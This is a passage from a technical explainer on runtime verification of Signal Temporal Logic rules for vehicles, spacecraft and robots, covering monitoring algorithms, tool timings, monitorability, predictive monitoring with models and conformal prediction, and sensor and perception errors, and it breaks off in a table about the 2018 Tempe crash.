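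Each node has a list of intervals, one for each moment at which the node above needs a value. The predicate in the first branch needs entries for seconds 0 to 3. The predicate below "eventually" needs entries for seconds 0 to 5, because the last window ends at second 5. When a reading arrives, the algorithm replaces the placeholder [−10, 40] for that second with the exact margin and passes the change upwards. It updates a node only if something below it has changed.

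Finding the maximum or minimum over each window takes the most computation. Comparing all the values in every window would take time proportional to the window's length at each step. Deshmukh and colleagues use a method by Lemire that keeps only the values that could still become the maximum. When a new value arrives, the method deletes every earlier value that is no larger, since those values will leave the window sooner and can no longer be the maximum. The remaining values are in descending order, so the first is the current maximum, and the method deletes it when it leaves the window.

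For the margins 2, −1, −3, −2, 1 and 3, the list after second 2 is 2, −1, −3, and the maximum is 2. At second 3, 2 leaves the window and −2 displaces −3, so the list becomes −1, −2 and the maximum is −1. At second 4, −1 leaves and 1 displaces −2. At second 5, 3 displaces 1. The maxima are therefore 2, −1, 1 and 3, as in the table. Each value enters and leaves the list once, so the average work per reading stays the same however long the window is, although a single reading can still cause many deletions. For intervals, the algorithm keeps one list for the lower ends and one for the upper ends.

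Memory depends on how many samples fit into the horizon, so doubling the sampling rate roughly doubles the storage in the worst case.

### Stopping simulations early

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulations, where an early verdict lets the user stop a run and save computing time. The first case was an industrial model of a diesel engine's air path, which had more than 3,000 blocks and took 5 seconds to simulate 1 second of operation. They checked two kinds of rule, an upper limit on a signal and a requirement that the signal settle within a set time after a large deviation. They used 1,000 traces for each of five parameter settings.

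Without early stopping, each set of 1,000 runs took about 33.4 hours. With the best limit, the monitor stopped 801 runs early and reduced the time to 26.2 hours, a saving of 22%. Many of those runs must have been well advanced when they stopped, or the saving would have been larger. The other settings saved 19%, 8%, 8% and nothing. The setting that saved nothing used parameters chosen to make the monitor read every trace to the end, and there the monitor added only 0.1 to 0.2% to the running time.

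The second case was CPSGrader, an automatic grader for an online course. Students submit programs for a robot, the grader simulates each one for up to 60 seconds, and STL formulas describe typical faults. For example, F[0,60] G[0,5] (bump_right ∨ bump_left) detects a robot that keeps pressing against an obstacle for 5 seconds. Across nine formulas, with 1,451 to 1,778 traces each, early stopping reduced total simulation time by 10%, from 2,598 to 2,339 minutes.

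Deshmukh and colleagues write that most of the formulas saved more than 10%, but their own figures show this for only four of the nine. They also write that monitoring took less than 1% of simulation time. That holds for seven formulas, which each needed between 6 and 30 seconds of monitoring in total. The bumping formula needed 268 seconds, or nearly 2%. A formula called what_hill needed about 25 minutes, or a tenth of its simulation time, and saved only 6 minutes of simulation. Recomputing everything at each step would have taken 13 times as long for what_hill and 45 to 84 times as long for the others.

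### The cost per sample in current tools

Yamaguchi and colleagues timed RTAMT on a desktop computer with an Intel i9-10900K processor and 128 GB of memory. They tested online monitoring with the rule G[0,k] (a + b ≥ −2), for k from 100 to 1 million. The version with a C++ core was roughly ten times faster than the pure Python version, especially for long windows. The slowest configuration, a Python version that can handle readings at irregular times, took about 0.5 milliseconds per sample.

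Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) compare four ways of reaching a verdict within one tool, *MSTLO*, a newer library written in Rust: delayed robustness, delayed true/false verdicts, early true/false verdicts and robust satisfaction intervals. They timed all four, along with RTAMT, on a MacBook with an M4 Pro chip and 24 GB of memory. The signal was a wave between −1 and 1, sampled once a second for 20,000 samples. The table gives microseconds per sample, averaged over 50 runs, using the Rust version of MSTLO.

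| Rule | MSTLO, delayed robustness | MSTLO, early true/false | MSTLO, intervals | RTAMT, regular samples | RTAMT, irregular samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0.5 ∧ x > −0.5 | 0.156 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 3.10 | 106 |
| G[0,1000] (x > 0.5 → F[0,100] x < 0) | 0.287 | 0.268 | 469 | 4.76 | 77.3 |
| x < 0.5 U[0,1000] x < 0 | 4.39 | 1.12 | 2,730 | 218 | not supported |

The second rule has the same form as the gap rule, but the choice of output affects its running time far more than the choice of tool. Intervals took about 1,600 times as long as delayed robustness. A delayed monitor receives each value once, in final form, and Lemire's method soon discards most of them. With intervals, a new sample can change many stored results, and MSTLO can seldom discard intervals that overlap, so it still has to search its whole store. That store held an average of 1,111 entries for intervals, 105 for delayed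 robustness and 3 for true/false verdicts. An engineer who needs an early alarm but no margin can therefore have the alarm with almost no extra computation.

The time per sample also depends on the operator. With delayed or early true/false verdicts, it stays constant for "always" as the window grows, but increases linearly for "until", which cannot use Lemire's method. With intervals, it grows linearly for "always" and quadratically for "until".

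The monitor's computing time depends on the number of samples in a window, not its duration. A window of 1,000 samples covers more than a quarter of an hour at one sample a second, but only 10 seconds at 100 samples a second. On this laptop, the slowest case takes 2.73 milliseconds, which fits into the 10 milliseconds between samples at the higher rate but would not fit into the 1 millisecond between samples at 1,000 samples a second.

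The comparison with RTAMT comes from MSTLO's developers, and part of the speed difference is due to the programming languages used. Even when they called MSTLO from Python, it was about 13 times faster than RTAMT's monitor for regular samples on the first two rules and 50 times faster on the third. Thomsen and colleagues attribute some of this gap to RTAMT's heavier use of Python. RTAMT's monitor for regular samples also doesn't use the sliding-window method, so its computation time grows with the window length even for "always".

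Kenwright and colleagues report even shorter running times, between 6.7 and 206.5 nanoseconds per tick on a 2020 MacBook Pro. They compile each monitor to C as a fixed circuit of elementary checks. The number of checks is the product of the widths of all windows except the innermost, and their largest example needed 65. Two outer windows of 1,000 ticks each would require a million checks, so the approach suits rules with short windows.

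### Rules that no finite trace can settle

Some rules have no horizon. "The car eventually reaches its destination", with no deadline, is true as soon as the car arrives, but no finite trace can refute it, because a car that has not arrived yet may still do so. A monitor can refute an unbounded "always" but never confirm it. Other rules can be neither confirmed nor refuted. If every request must eventually be followed by a grant, a later grant can still satisfy any waiting request, and a new request might never be granted.

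*Monitorability* concerns which rules a monitor can settle. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, call a rule violation-monitorable if some monitor detects every violation after a finite time and never raises a false alarm. A rule is satisfaction-monitorable if the same holds for detecting satisfaction. They give a test for metric temporal logic based only on the formula's syntax. The test rewrites every temporal operator in terms of "until", ignores each "until" with a bounded interval, and counts the negations that apply to each of the others. If all the counts are odd, the rule is violation-monitorable. If all are even, it is satisfaction-monitorable. If the formula has no unbounded "until", it is both.

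Suppose the gap rule has to hold for the whole drive: G ( gap < 10 → F[0,2] gap ≥ 10 ). "Always φ" means "not eventually not φ", so the "until" that defines this "eventually" is under one negation. The "eventually" inside the rule doesn't count because it has a deadline. The rule is therefore violation-monitorable, however long the drive lasts. Without the 2-second deadline, the inner "eventually" would count too, and because it is under an even number of negations, the formula would fail both tests, like the rule about requests and grants.

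The test covers formulas of any depth, but Amara and colleagues do not claim it identifies every monitorable formula of metric temporal logic. Their proofs are about sequences of time-stamped events, whereas STL describes real-valued signals. The argument about deadlines carries over naturally to a sampled signal if each sample counts as an event, but they don't prove a version for STL.

Deshmukh and colleagues show that, for several common patterns of open-ended rule, a monitor can avoid unlimited memory use by keeping a short summary in place of older samples. For the gap rule over a whole drive, the monitor needs only the lowest value among all completed windows and the samples from the last 2 seconds, provided there is a minimum time between samples. In the example, that lowest value is −1 from second 3 onwards and can never rise. Kenwright and colleagues likewise have their monitors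 report "false" permanently after the first violation, but note that the separate verdicts for each window are often more informative.

The robustness computed for an open-ended rule can also mislead. For "always eventually gap ≥ 10", Deshmukh and colleagues' formula reduces to the current margin, which is −1 at second 1 and 3 at second 5. This is the correct robustness if the trace ends at that moment, but it gives no information about a drive that continues. Thomsen and colleagues point out that for many such rules, the interval over all continuations would never narrow from its full range. MSTLO therefore accepts only bounded operators, and Thomsen and colleagues advise users to choose a sufficiently large bound. This restores a horizon, but for some rules and types of output, a larger bound also requires more computation per sample.

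Researchers disagree about how much monitorability should guarantee. Grosen and colleagues, in 2025 work discussed by Amara and colleagues, require only that a verdict always remains possible. Consider the rule that whenever event c occurs, event b follows 2 to 5 time units later, and c eventually occurs again after that b. At any time, a c followed by more than 5 time units without a b would refute the rule, so it is monitorable in this weaker sense. But if c occurs once, b follows on time and then only b occurs forever, the system has broken the rule and no monitor will ever report it. Amara and colleagues' definition excludes the rule for this reason.

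Amara and colleagues' definition does not require a monitor to give its verdict as early as possible. No algorithm can always do so for metric temporal logic, because it would have to recognise before the first event when a rule is true of every trace, and that problem is undecidable. Their monitors will always report a violation of a violation-monitorable rule, but sometimes later than the data would allow.

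## Can a monitor warn before the rule is broken?

A monitor that rules out physically impossible continuations of the trace can reach a verdict sooner than one that relies on robust satisfaction intervals alone. To rule them out, it needs either a mathematical model of how the system moves or a predictor trained on recorded traces. Learned predictions need a margin for error because, unlike a mathematical model, they can't establish that a violation is unavoidable.

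### When braking comes too late

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. It must always keep a gap of at least 10 metres, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres, so the car needs a gap of at least 35 metres when it starts to brake.

When the gap is 33 metres, the predicate "the gap is at least 10 metres" is true with a margin of 23 metres, but the car can no longer keep the rule. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, the gap falls below 10 metres after about 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds if it doesn't brake.

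In *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, Han, Li and Yin (2025) treat a vehicle in this position as having already violated the rule. They call a partial trace "violated" if no permitted sequence of control inputs could complete it and satisfy the rule, and "feasible" if at least one could. Feasibility also depends on how much of the rule remains to be satisfied. If the rule covered only the next second, the car at 33 metres could still satisfy it, because under full braking it would travel 16 metres in that time, leaving a gap of 17 metres.

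### Working backwards from the end of the rule

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute in advance the set of states from which the system can still meet the rest of the rule. They do this for every time step and call the results *feasible sets*. Their model has the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

where x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is the control input, such as braking or steering. The monitor must know f and the limits on u, but not which input the controller will choose.

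The computation starts at the last step of the rule and works backwards. If the rule requires the system to stay in a safe region, a state is feasible at step k if it lies in that region and some permitted input leads to a feasible state at step k + 1. If the rule requires the system to reach a target by a deadline, a state is feasible if it is already in the target and can still meet the later parts of the rule, or if some permitted input leads to a feasible state at the next step. At the deadline, only a state in the target qualifies. During operation, the monitor looks up whether the current state is in the feasible set for the current step.

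In one example, the system follows the model x(k+1) = 0.2x(k)² + 0.16x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1, and the last part of the rule requires x to stay between 0 and 1 from step 12 to step 15. If x is above about 2.79 at step 11, then even the lowest input, u = −1, leaves x above 1 at step 12, so the trace must break the rule. A monitor that uses the model therefore reports the violation at step 11, one step before a monitor without the model could.

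A monitor that uses a model of the system can warn long before the rule is broken. In *Model predictive monitoring of dynamical systems for signal temporal logic specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2024) simulate a spacecraft that must come within 5 metres of its target along each axis, at reduced speed, within 30 minutes. Because the model included the spacecraft's limits on speed and thrust, the monitor could detect after 9.5 minutes that the spacecraft would not arrive in time. Without the model, the monitor would have had to wait for the deadline unless the spacecraft broke another part of the rule first.

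Yu and colleagues argue that early alarms leave more time for corrective action, but if the feasible sets are exact, the alarm comes only when no action can prevent the violation. A late alarm can still be useful, since engineers can reschedule the rest of the spacecraft's mission and a car can brake to make a collision less severe. But the monitor has to warn while the state is still feasible if the violation is to be prevented.

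Exact sets are hard to compute for nonlinear systems, but approximate sets can provide such a warning. A set that is too large can make the monitor miss an unavoidable violation, and a set that is too small causes false alarms. In their 2022 paper, Yu and colleagues recommend the smaller set for safety-critical systems. In the braking example, a monitor that required 40 metres instead of 35 would sometimes warn unnecessarily, but the car would still have room to stop.

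### When the past matters too

Both papers exclude formulas with one temporal operator inside another, such as the gap rule, G[0,3] ( gap < 10 → F[0,2] gap ≥ 10 ). For such a rule, the current state alone doesn't determine whether the rest of the rule can still be satisfied.

Suppose the gap can grow by at most 3 metres per second. In the recorded trace, the gap was 9 metres at second 1, so it had to reach 10 at second 3, which required at least 7 at second 2. It was exactly 7, so the car could still recover in time. If it had been 6, the monitor could have reported a violation at second 2, one second before the interval method. But if the gap had been 10 metres at second 1, the car would have had until second 4 to recover, and 6 metres at second 2 would have been enough.

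Han and colleagues handle this by recording whether each predicate was true, was false or is still unknown at each time step. They compute a separate feasible set for each possible record. During operation, the monitor updates the record and looks up the matching set, which takes the same time at every step.

The number of records is the main obstacle. *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2026) gives a worst case of 2^(nk) records at step k for n predicates. The gap rule has one predicate and a horizon of 5 seconds, so one reading a second gives at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 sets. With ten readings a second, the horizon is 50 steps and the bound is above 10¹⁵. The computation needed for each set also rises steeply with the number of state variables.

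Their examples are correspondingly small. In one, a heated room must be between 20 and 25 °C at least once in every 5-minute window that starts within the first 10 minutes. Two simulated traces are identical until minute 13, when one leaves the feasible set and triggers an alarm. This alarm comes at most 2 minutes before the last deadline. In another example, a vehicle must reach a target position at close to zero speed and stay there. The computed sets allow high speeds only far from the target, as the stopping distance would suggest.

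Han and colleagues prove that their monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations. The proof assumes exact feasible sets, but the 2026 paper approximates them on a grid of states and inputs. A verdict for a state near the edge of a set can therefore be wrong.

### Predicting the trace from data

Engineers often have no accurate model of a system's surroundings, such as how other drivers behave. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use recorded traces instead. They train a neural network to predict the next states from the states so far, append the prediction to the observed part of the trace, and calculate the robustness of the combined trace. Because the network only predicts states, engineers can reuse it for a new rule without retraining.

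Suppose the predicted robustness of the gap rule is 0.5 metres. How reassuring this is depends on how large the prediction errors tend to be. *Conformal prediction* estimates this from errors on data the network has not seen. In split conformal prediction, the version used here, the engineer divides the recorded traces into two parts, trains the network on one and measures its errors on the other. Errors on the training traces would usually be too small, because the network was fitted to them.

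Say there are 19 held-out traces, each from a separate drive. For each one, the engineer computes

error = predicted robustness − actual robustness

A positive error means the prediction was too optimistic. For 90% coverage, the engineer takes the 18th smallest of the 19 errors as the margin. For n errors, the rank to use is (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up, which here is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.

If the next drive resembles the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors, assuming no ties. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the held-out errors only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has probability 2/20, so the margin is large enough with probability 90%. This argument does not depend on how accurate the network is or how its errors are distributed, although an inaccurate network gets a large margin.

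If the 18th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the monitor subtracts 0.8 from each new prediction. A predicted robustness of 1.5 gives a lower bound of 0.7, so the monitor does not warn. A predicted robustness of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.3, so it warns. In the second case the network still predicts that the car will follow the rule, but past errors were too large to rely on that prediction at the 90% level.

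Higher coverage requires more data. With 19 held-out errors, 95% coverage requires using the largest one. 99% coverage would require the 20th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the margin becomes infinite. A finite margin at 99% coverage requires at least 99 errors.

### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, in which someone draws 19 held-out drives and one new drive, computes the margin and checks whether it covers the new error. Lindemann and colleagues call this marginal coverage and note that it does not guarantee 90% coverage for any particular held-out set. With only 19 errors from independent drives, there is about an 8% chance that the margin covers less than 80% of future drives. With several thousand errors, coverage is almost always close to 90%.

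The 90% is also an average over all drives, so the probability of coverage in the present situation may be different. Suppose one drive in ten takes place in rain, and the margin covers every error on dry roads but none in rain. Average coverage is then 90%, but for a car driving in rain it is zero.

The figure also doesn't apply to the drives on which the monitor stays silent. On average, at most 10% of all drives can be silent violations, where the monitor gives a positive lower bound and the car breaks the rule anyway. That is at most about 100 in 1,000 drives. If the monitor stays silent on only 200 of the 1,000, those 100 could be half of the silent drives. The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues is easy to misread here because it states that the rule holds with the chosen probability if the predicted robustness exceeds the margin, but their proof supports only the average over all drives.

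The coverage also holds only for a single check made at a time chosen in advance. If a monitor repeats the check every second during a drive, the probability that all its bounds are correct can be well below 90%.

### How the margins performed

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method with a coverage target of 95%. A simulated F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds while manoeuvring to avoid the ground. They also monitored two neural-network controllers that steered a car through a long left turn in CARLA. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre after the first 10 seconds. One controller had learned by imitation, and the other used a safety function learned from expert demonstrations. Each test used 100 new traces.

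| System | Held-out traces for the margin | Errors within the margin | Positive bound but rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 5,680 | 96 of 100 | 0 |
| Car, imitation controller | 200 | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Car, safety-function controller | 200 | 95 of 100 | 0 |

Coverage is close to the target in all three cases, although with 100 traces chance alone shifts the count by about 2 either way. The last column is weaker evidence, because a useless monitor that warned on every trace would never give a positive bound and so would score 0 there. The method limits how often a violation occurs without a warning, but not how often the monitor gives a false alarm.

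An indirect method, also tested on the F-16, puts a margin around the predicted altitude at each future step and computes the lowest robustness possible within those margins. This lets engineers see which part of a rule is at risk. But to cover all 200 steps together with 95% probability, the method divides the permitted 5% failure rate by 200, so each margin needs 99.975% coverage. Even with 5,680 held-out traces, this means setting each margin to the largest error observed at that step. The resulting bounds were more conservative than those of the direct method. For the car, 200 held-out traces were too few to use the indirect method at all.

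A monitor can also predict the robustness directly, without first predicting the trace. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) does this from the current state and tests the method on four simulated random processes. The method uses quantile regression to train a model that predicts a low and a high value, between which the robustness should usually fall. The model's errors on held-out data then determine how far to move both ends of this interval. Unlike a single fixed margin, the interval can be wider when the outcome is harder to predict. However, each new rule requires a new predictor.

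*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) pursues a more ambitious goal, an interval that contains the true robustness with a chosen probability from any starting state. Calibrating on a mixture of states does not achieve this by itself, because coverage can be right on average but too low from a particular state, as with the car in rain.

### When deployment differs from calibration

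The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the 20 drives would not change their joint distribution. Independent drives under the same conditions meet this requirement. If the engineer collected the 19 errors in summer and the new drive takes place on ice, the new error is more likely to be among the largest, and the 90% figure no longer holds. A different city can have the same effect if drivers there leave smaller gaps, and a software update to the car's controller can too, since the network learned to predict how the old controller behaved. The monitor itself can also cause a change if its warnings make the car brake, because later traces will then differ from those recorded without warnings.

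*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) responds to this problem by widening the margin. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does the same for rules that also involve space. It treats the held-out traces and the new trace as coming from different distributions, and subtracts a margin large enough to allow for the difference.

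Total variation distance measures the difference between calibration and deployment as the largest change in any event's probability. If that distance is at most 5 percentage points, coverage can fall by at most 5 points, so calibrating for 95% still guarantees 90% after the shift. With 19 held-out errors, calibrating for 95% instead of 90% raises the margin from the 18th smallest error to the largest. If the largest is 1.4 metres, a predicted robustness of 1.2 metres gives a lower bound of −0.2 instead of 0.4, and the monitor warns when it otherwise would not.

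If the permitted shift is 10 points, the engineer would have to calibrate for 100%, and no amount of held-out data gives a finite margin. The engineer also needs a basis for the bound on the shift. An engineer can't tell from summer drives how different winter will be, and one who has recorded enough winter drives to find out could often calibrate on those instead.

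## What happens when the state is estimated rather than known?

So far, we have assumed that the gap is known exactly at every past second and that only its future values are uncertain. Real sensors make errors, so a rule can remain undecided even after every reading has arrived. If the error has a known limit, the monitor can calculate which verdicts are still possible. But when a perception system misses an object, the error can far exceed any such limit, and the monitor can return a definite verdict of "safe" in a dangerous situation.

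### Intervals instead of exact readings

Suppose the car again records gaps of 12, 9, 7, 8, 11 and 13 metres, but its sensor can be off by up to 1.5 metres. When the reading is 9 metres at second 1, the true gap is between 7.5 and 10.5 metres, so the margin above 10 metres is between −2.5 and 0.5. The largest margins in the rule's four 2-second windows lie in the intervals [0.5, 3.5], [−2.5, 0.5], [−0.5, 2.5] and [1.5, 4.5]. The robustness is the minimum of these margins, so it is between −2.5 and 0.5, and the car may have kept the rule or broken it.

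The calculation resembles the one for unfinished traces, but waiting no longer helps because the horizon has passed. Only a more accurate sensor could settle the verdict. An error limit below 1 metre would be enough, because an error in the readings changes the robustness by at most the same amount.

*Extending Signal Temporal Logic with Quantitative Semantics by Intervals for Robust Monitoring* (Zhong, Jordan and Provost, 2020) uses intervals to represent uncertain values and timing. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) also allows uncertainty in the predicates, so a limit in a rule can be a range, such as 9.5 to 10.5 metres. As with unfinished traces, the verdict stays open if the robustness interval includes both positive and negative values. Baird et al. prove that the actual robustness always lies within the interval,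 so a definite verdict is correct as long as the errors stay within their stated limits.

The extra computation is small. Baird and colleagues monitored a recorded flight of a miniature blimp, with errors of up to 2 centimetres in position and 7.5 centimetres per second in velocity. Ordinary robustness took 3.5 milliseconds per time step to compute and the interval version took 7.3, about as long as two ordinary calculations.

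The interval can be wider than necessary, but it is provably exact if the formula has no negations and no predicate's value falls as the state variables increase. The gap rule meets these conditions once its "if … then" is rewritten as an "or". In a simulated control problem that did not meet them, the interval was still exact at 107 of 119 time steps.

### When readings share an error

Suppose one sensor measures two objects at 9 and 7 metres, and a calibration error of up to 1.5 metres shifts both readings by the same amount. The true distances lie in [7.5, 10.5] and [5.5, 8.5]. A monitor that treats these intervals separately cannot determine which object is closer, because they overlap and the difference it calculates ranges from −1 to 5 metres. The true difference is 2 metres, since the shared error cancels out.

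*Affine arithmetic* avoids this loss by giving each source of error its own symbol. If ε stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1, the distances become 9 + 1.5ε and 7 + 1.5ε. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2.

Most sensors have both a fixed offset, which affects every reading equally, and a random error, which changes from one reading to the next. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, note that data sheets routinely give a limit for each. If the 1.5 metres consists of an offset of up to 1 metre and a random error of up to 0.5, the difference between the two objects is between 1 and 3 metres, so their order is still certain.

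Finkbeiner and colleagues' monitor applies this reasoning to whole STL formulas. Its unknowns are the sensor's offset and, for each reading, the random error and the true value. Linear equations connect these unknowns to the readings, and further constraints express the formula. A constraint solver then checks whether the formula could be true and whether it could be false. If only one is possible, the verdict is definite. They prove that the monitor leaves a verdict open only when the readings are compatible with both.

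They illustrate the benefit with a quantity that must stay between 2 and 5, measured with an offset of up to 0.5 and a random error of up to 0.5. They wrongly claim that readings of 5.7 and 2.6 prove a violation. An offset of 0.5 with random errors of 0.5 and 0 would put the true values at 4.7 and 2.1, both within the limits. The argument works if the second reading is 1.6. The readings are then 4.1 apart, and random errors can explain at most 1 of that, so the true values are at least 3.1 apart and can't both fit into a range 3 wide. Intervals would not reveal this violation, because each reading on its own could come from a true value within the limits.

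Accounting for errors shared between readings does not narrow the robustness interval for the gap rule. The robustness is −2.5 if every reading is 1.5 metres too high and 0.5 if every reading is 1.5 metres too low, so a shared offset can still produce both ends of the interval. The method helps when a rule compares readings with each other or sets limits in opposite directions.

The solver can also use a linear model of how the system moves, which lets the monitor reason about variables and times that no sensor measured. In the example, a sensor reads one of two state variables at steps 1 and 5, and that variable must stay at or above 0.2 throughout. The model reverses the variable's sign over those four steps, apart from a disturbance of at most 0.24, so the monitor correctly reports a violation. But every trace of this model violates the requirement, whatever the sensor reads, so the example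 is little evidence that the readings are useful.

One solver took about 300 milliseconds on this small problem, and another, specialised in linear constraints, took 9.4 milliseconds. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. Finkbeiner and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, because their proof relies on readings that carry no information.

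### Limiting the number of error symbols

A monitor checking an STL rule with a finite horizon can discard the symbols that represent old random errors. It can't do this for a robot that calculates its position by adding up acceleration measurements, because every past error remains in the current position. At ten readings a second, an hour of operation adds 36,000 error symbols.

*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in RLola, a monitoring language in which users define new quantities by equations over sensor readings. The method represents the possible combinations of values as a *zonotope*, a type of symmetric shape. For the two objects at 9 and 7 metres, separate intervals allow every pair of distances in a square, but if the only error is a shared offset, only the pairs on the square's diagonal are possible. Each independent error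 adds another direction in which the shape can extend. When the number of directions exceeds a set limit, the monitor replaces the shape with a simpler one that contains it.

The simpler shape includes some impossible values, so it can cause false alarms. RLola raises an alarm when more than a chosen share of a quantity's possible range lies beyond the limit. The simpler shape widens each range equally on both sides, and Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that it never suppresses an alarm that the exact calculation would have raised, provided the chosen share is at most 50%.

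On simulated traces of an industrial robot that had to stay out of part of a factory, the best of six ways of simplifying the shape had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% for plain intervals. In a separate timing test, every method took less than 100 microseconds per reading.

The best simplification method depends on the current shape, so in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) let the monitor choose among four methods whenever it has to simplify. It can pick the one that gives the tightest result now, or predict the next few readings and pick the one that should give the tightest result later. They also trained small neural networks to imitate the choices of a version that knew the future readings. They tested the approach on a simulated robot arm with five joints and a forbidden region. The table gives false-alarm rates over 20 runs, with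 at most 150 directions.

| How the monitor simplifies | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Best single method (Combastel) throughout | 29.68% |
| Scott's method throughout | 39.70% |
| Best choice for the current step | 1.96% |
| Best choice over five steps, using predicted readings | 1.78% |
| One neural network | 5.08% |
| Three networks, with a prediction when they disagree | 1.79% |

Most of the improvement comes from switching between methods, and looking ahead adds little. The predictive version chose Scott's method about 86% of the time, although that method did badly when used alone. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that occasional use of the other methods gives the zonotope a form that Scott's method can handle. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small inexpensive computer, the networks ran almost as fast as the single methods, while the predictive search was much slower.

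When checked against a calculation that never simplifies its zonotope and assumes the same error limits, the monitor missed no alarms in about 700,000 events. It was not checked against the arm's true position. If an actual error exceeded those limits, both calculations could miss the violation.

### Lost, repeated and reordered readings

Errors can also arise between the sensor and the monitor. Suppose the reading of 9 metres at second 1 is lost and the monitor keeps using the previous value, 12 metres, until the next reading arrives. The robustness rises from −1 to +1, and the monitor passes a trace that broke the rule. If the monitor detects that the reading is missing, it can allow any gap from 0 to 50 metres at second 1. The robustness then lies between −2 and 1, so the monitor correctly leaves the verdict open.

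Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, describe such faults as changes to the trace in which a reading is repeated, lost, swapped with its neighbour or replaced by a different one. They mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and lost drone telemetry that forces engineers to tune monitors by hand. Their logic, EDMon, can be used to state precisely which rules keep their truth value under a given fault and which verdicts remain trustworthy. For example, repeating or swapping readings doesn't affect whether the gap was ever below 10 metres, but losing one can change the answer.

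EDMon extends linear temporal logic, so it has no margins in metres. Its fourth fault type, which Ferguson and colleagues call corruption, can change a reading by any amount. If any number of readings can be corrupted, any trace could have produced any record of the same length, so the record is useless as evidence. A monitor therefore has to assume a limit either on how wrong each reading can be or on how many readings can be badly wrong. Finkbeiner and colleagues suggested the second option in 2022 as future work. Their proposed monitor would withhold an alarm if changing a fixed number of readings could make the rule true.

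### When the car ahead disappears

Suppose the camera software fails to detect the vehicle ahead at seconds 1 to 3 and reports 50 metres, its maximum range. The monitor receives 12, 50, 50, 50, 11 and 13 metres. Every 2-second window now includes a reading of 50, so the monitor computes a robustness of 40, even though the car broke the rule. Interval semantics with an error limit of 1.5 metres gives [38.5, 41.5], which looks like strong evidence of safety.

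The limit would have to be 43 metres to cover this case, because the true gap at second 2 was 7 metres. With a limit that large, even a reading of 50 metres could mean a gap of 7, so the monitor could never confirm that the car was keeping its distance.

One missed detection can change the verdict. Even if the software loses the vehicle only at second 2, the robustness is still 3, because "eventually" depends only on the best moment in each window. With an "always" rule, by contrast, a single false detection close to the car triggers an alarm.

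A plausibility check can catch some of these errors. If the gap can't grow by more than 3 metres per second, the monitor can reject a sudden jump from 12 to 50 metres. The check has to allow for the vehicle ahead changing lanes, which can make the true gap jump. It can't help if the software never detects the vehicle, because the gap then reads a steady 50 metres from the start.

### Wrong labels and errors that last

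A perception system can also measure every distance correctly and still give the monitor the wrong input. Suppose a rule requires the vehicle to stay 10 metres from pedestrians. If the software labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the monitor doesn't apply the rule to that person and can't detect a violation. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of inconsistent labelling from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The software labelled an object a cyclist in two consecutive frames and a pedestrian in the next.

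Tracking software can also swap the identities of two vehicles. Suppose one vehicle is 8 metres ahead and another is 20 metres away in the next lane. If the software swaps them, the monitor uses a gap of 20 metres for the vehicle ahead and passes the trace. The swap would not affect a rule about the nearest vehicle in any lane, but such a rule would raise alarms about vehicles that pose no danger.

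How long an error lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. If a detector misses a vehicle in 10% of frames and each miss is independent, the probability that it misses the vehicle in three given consecutive frames is 1 in 1,000. But if the misses happen because the vehicle is dark and the road is unlit, the second and third misses are very likely once the first has occurred, even though the accuracy per frame is the same. Hekmatnejad and colleagues criticise the usual evaluation of image classifiers because it scores frames one at a time and ignores the relations between them.

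### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes the road as dry and lit by street lamps. KPBS (2019) reported that the car combined data from radar, lidar and a camera.

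According to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its classification several times. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

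The distances in the table assume a steady 40 miles per hour, the speed *Blind Spot* gives for 1.2 seconds before impact. The time of the last entry comes from Smart Cities Dive.

| Time before impact | What the system concluded | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | There is an object. | 100 metres |
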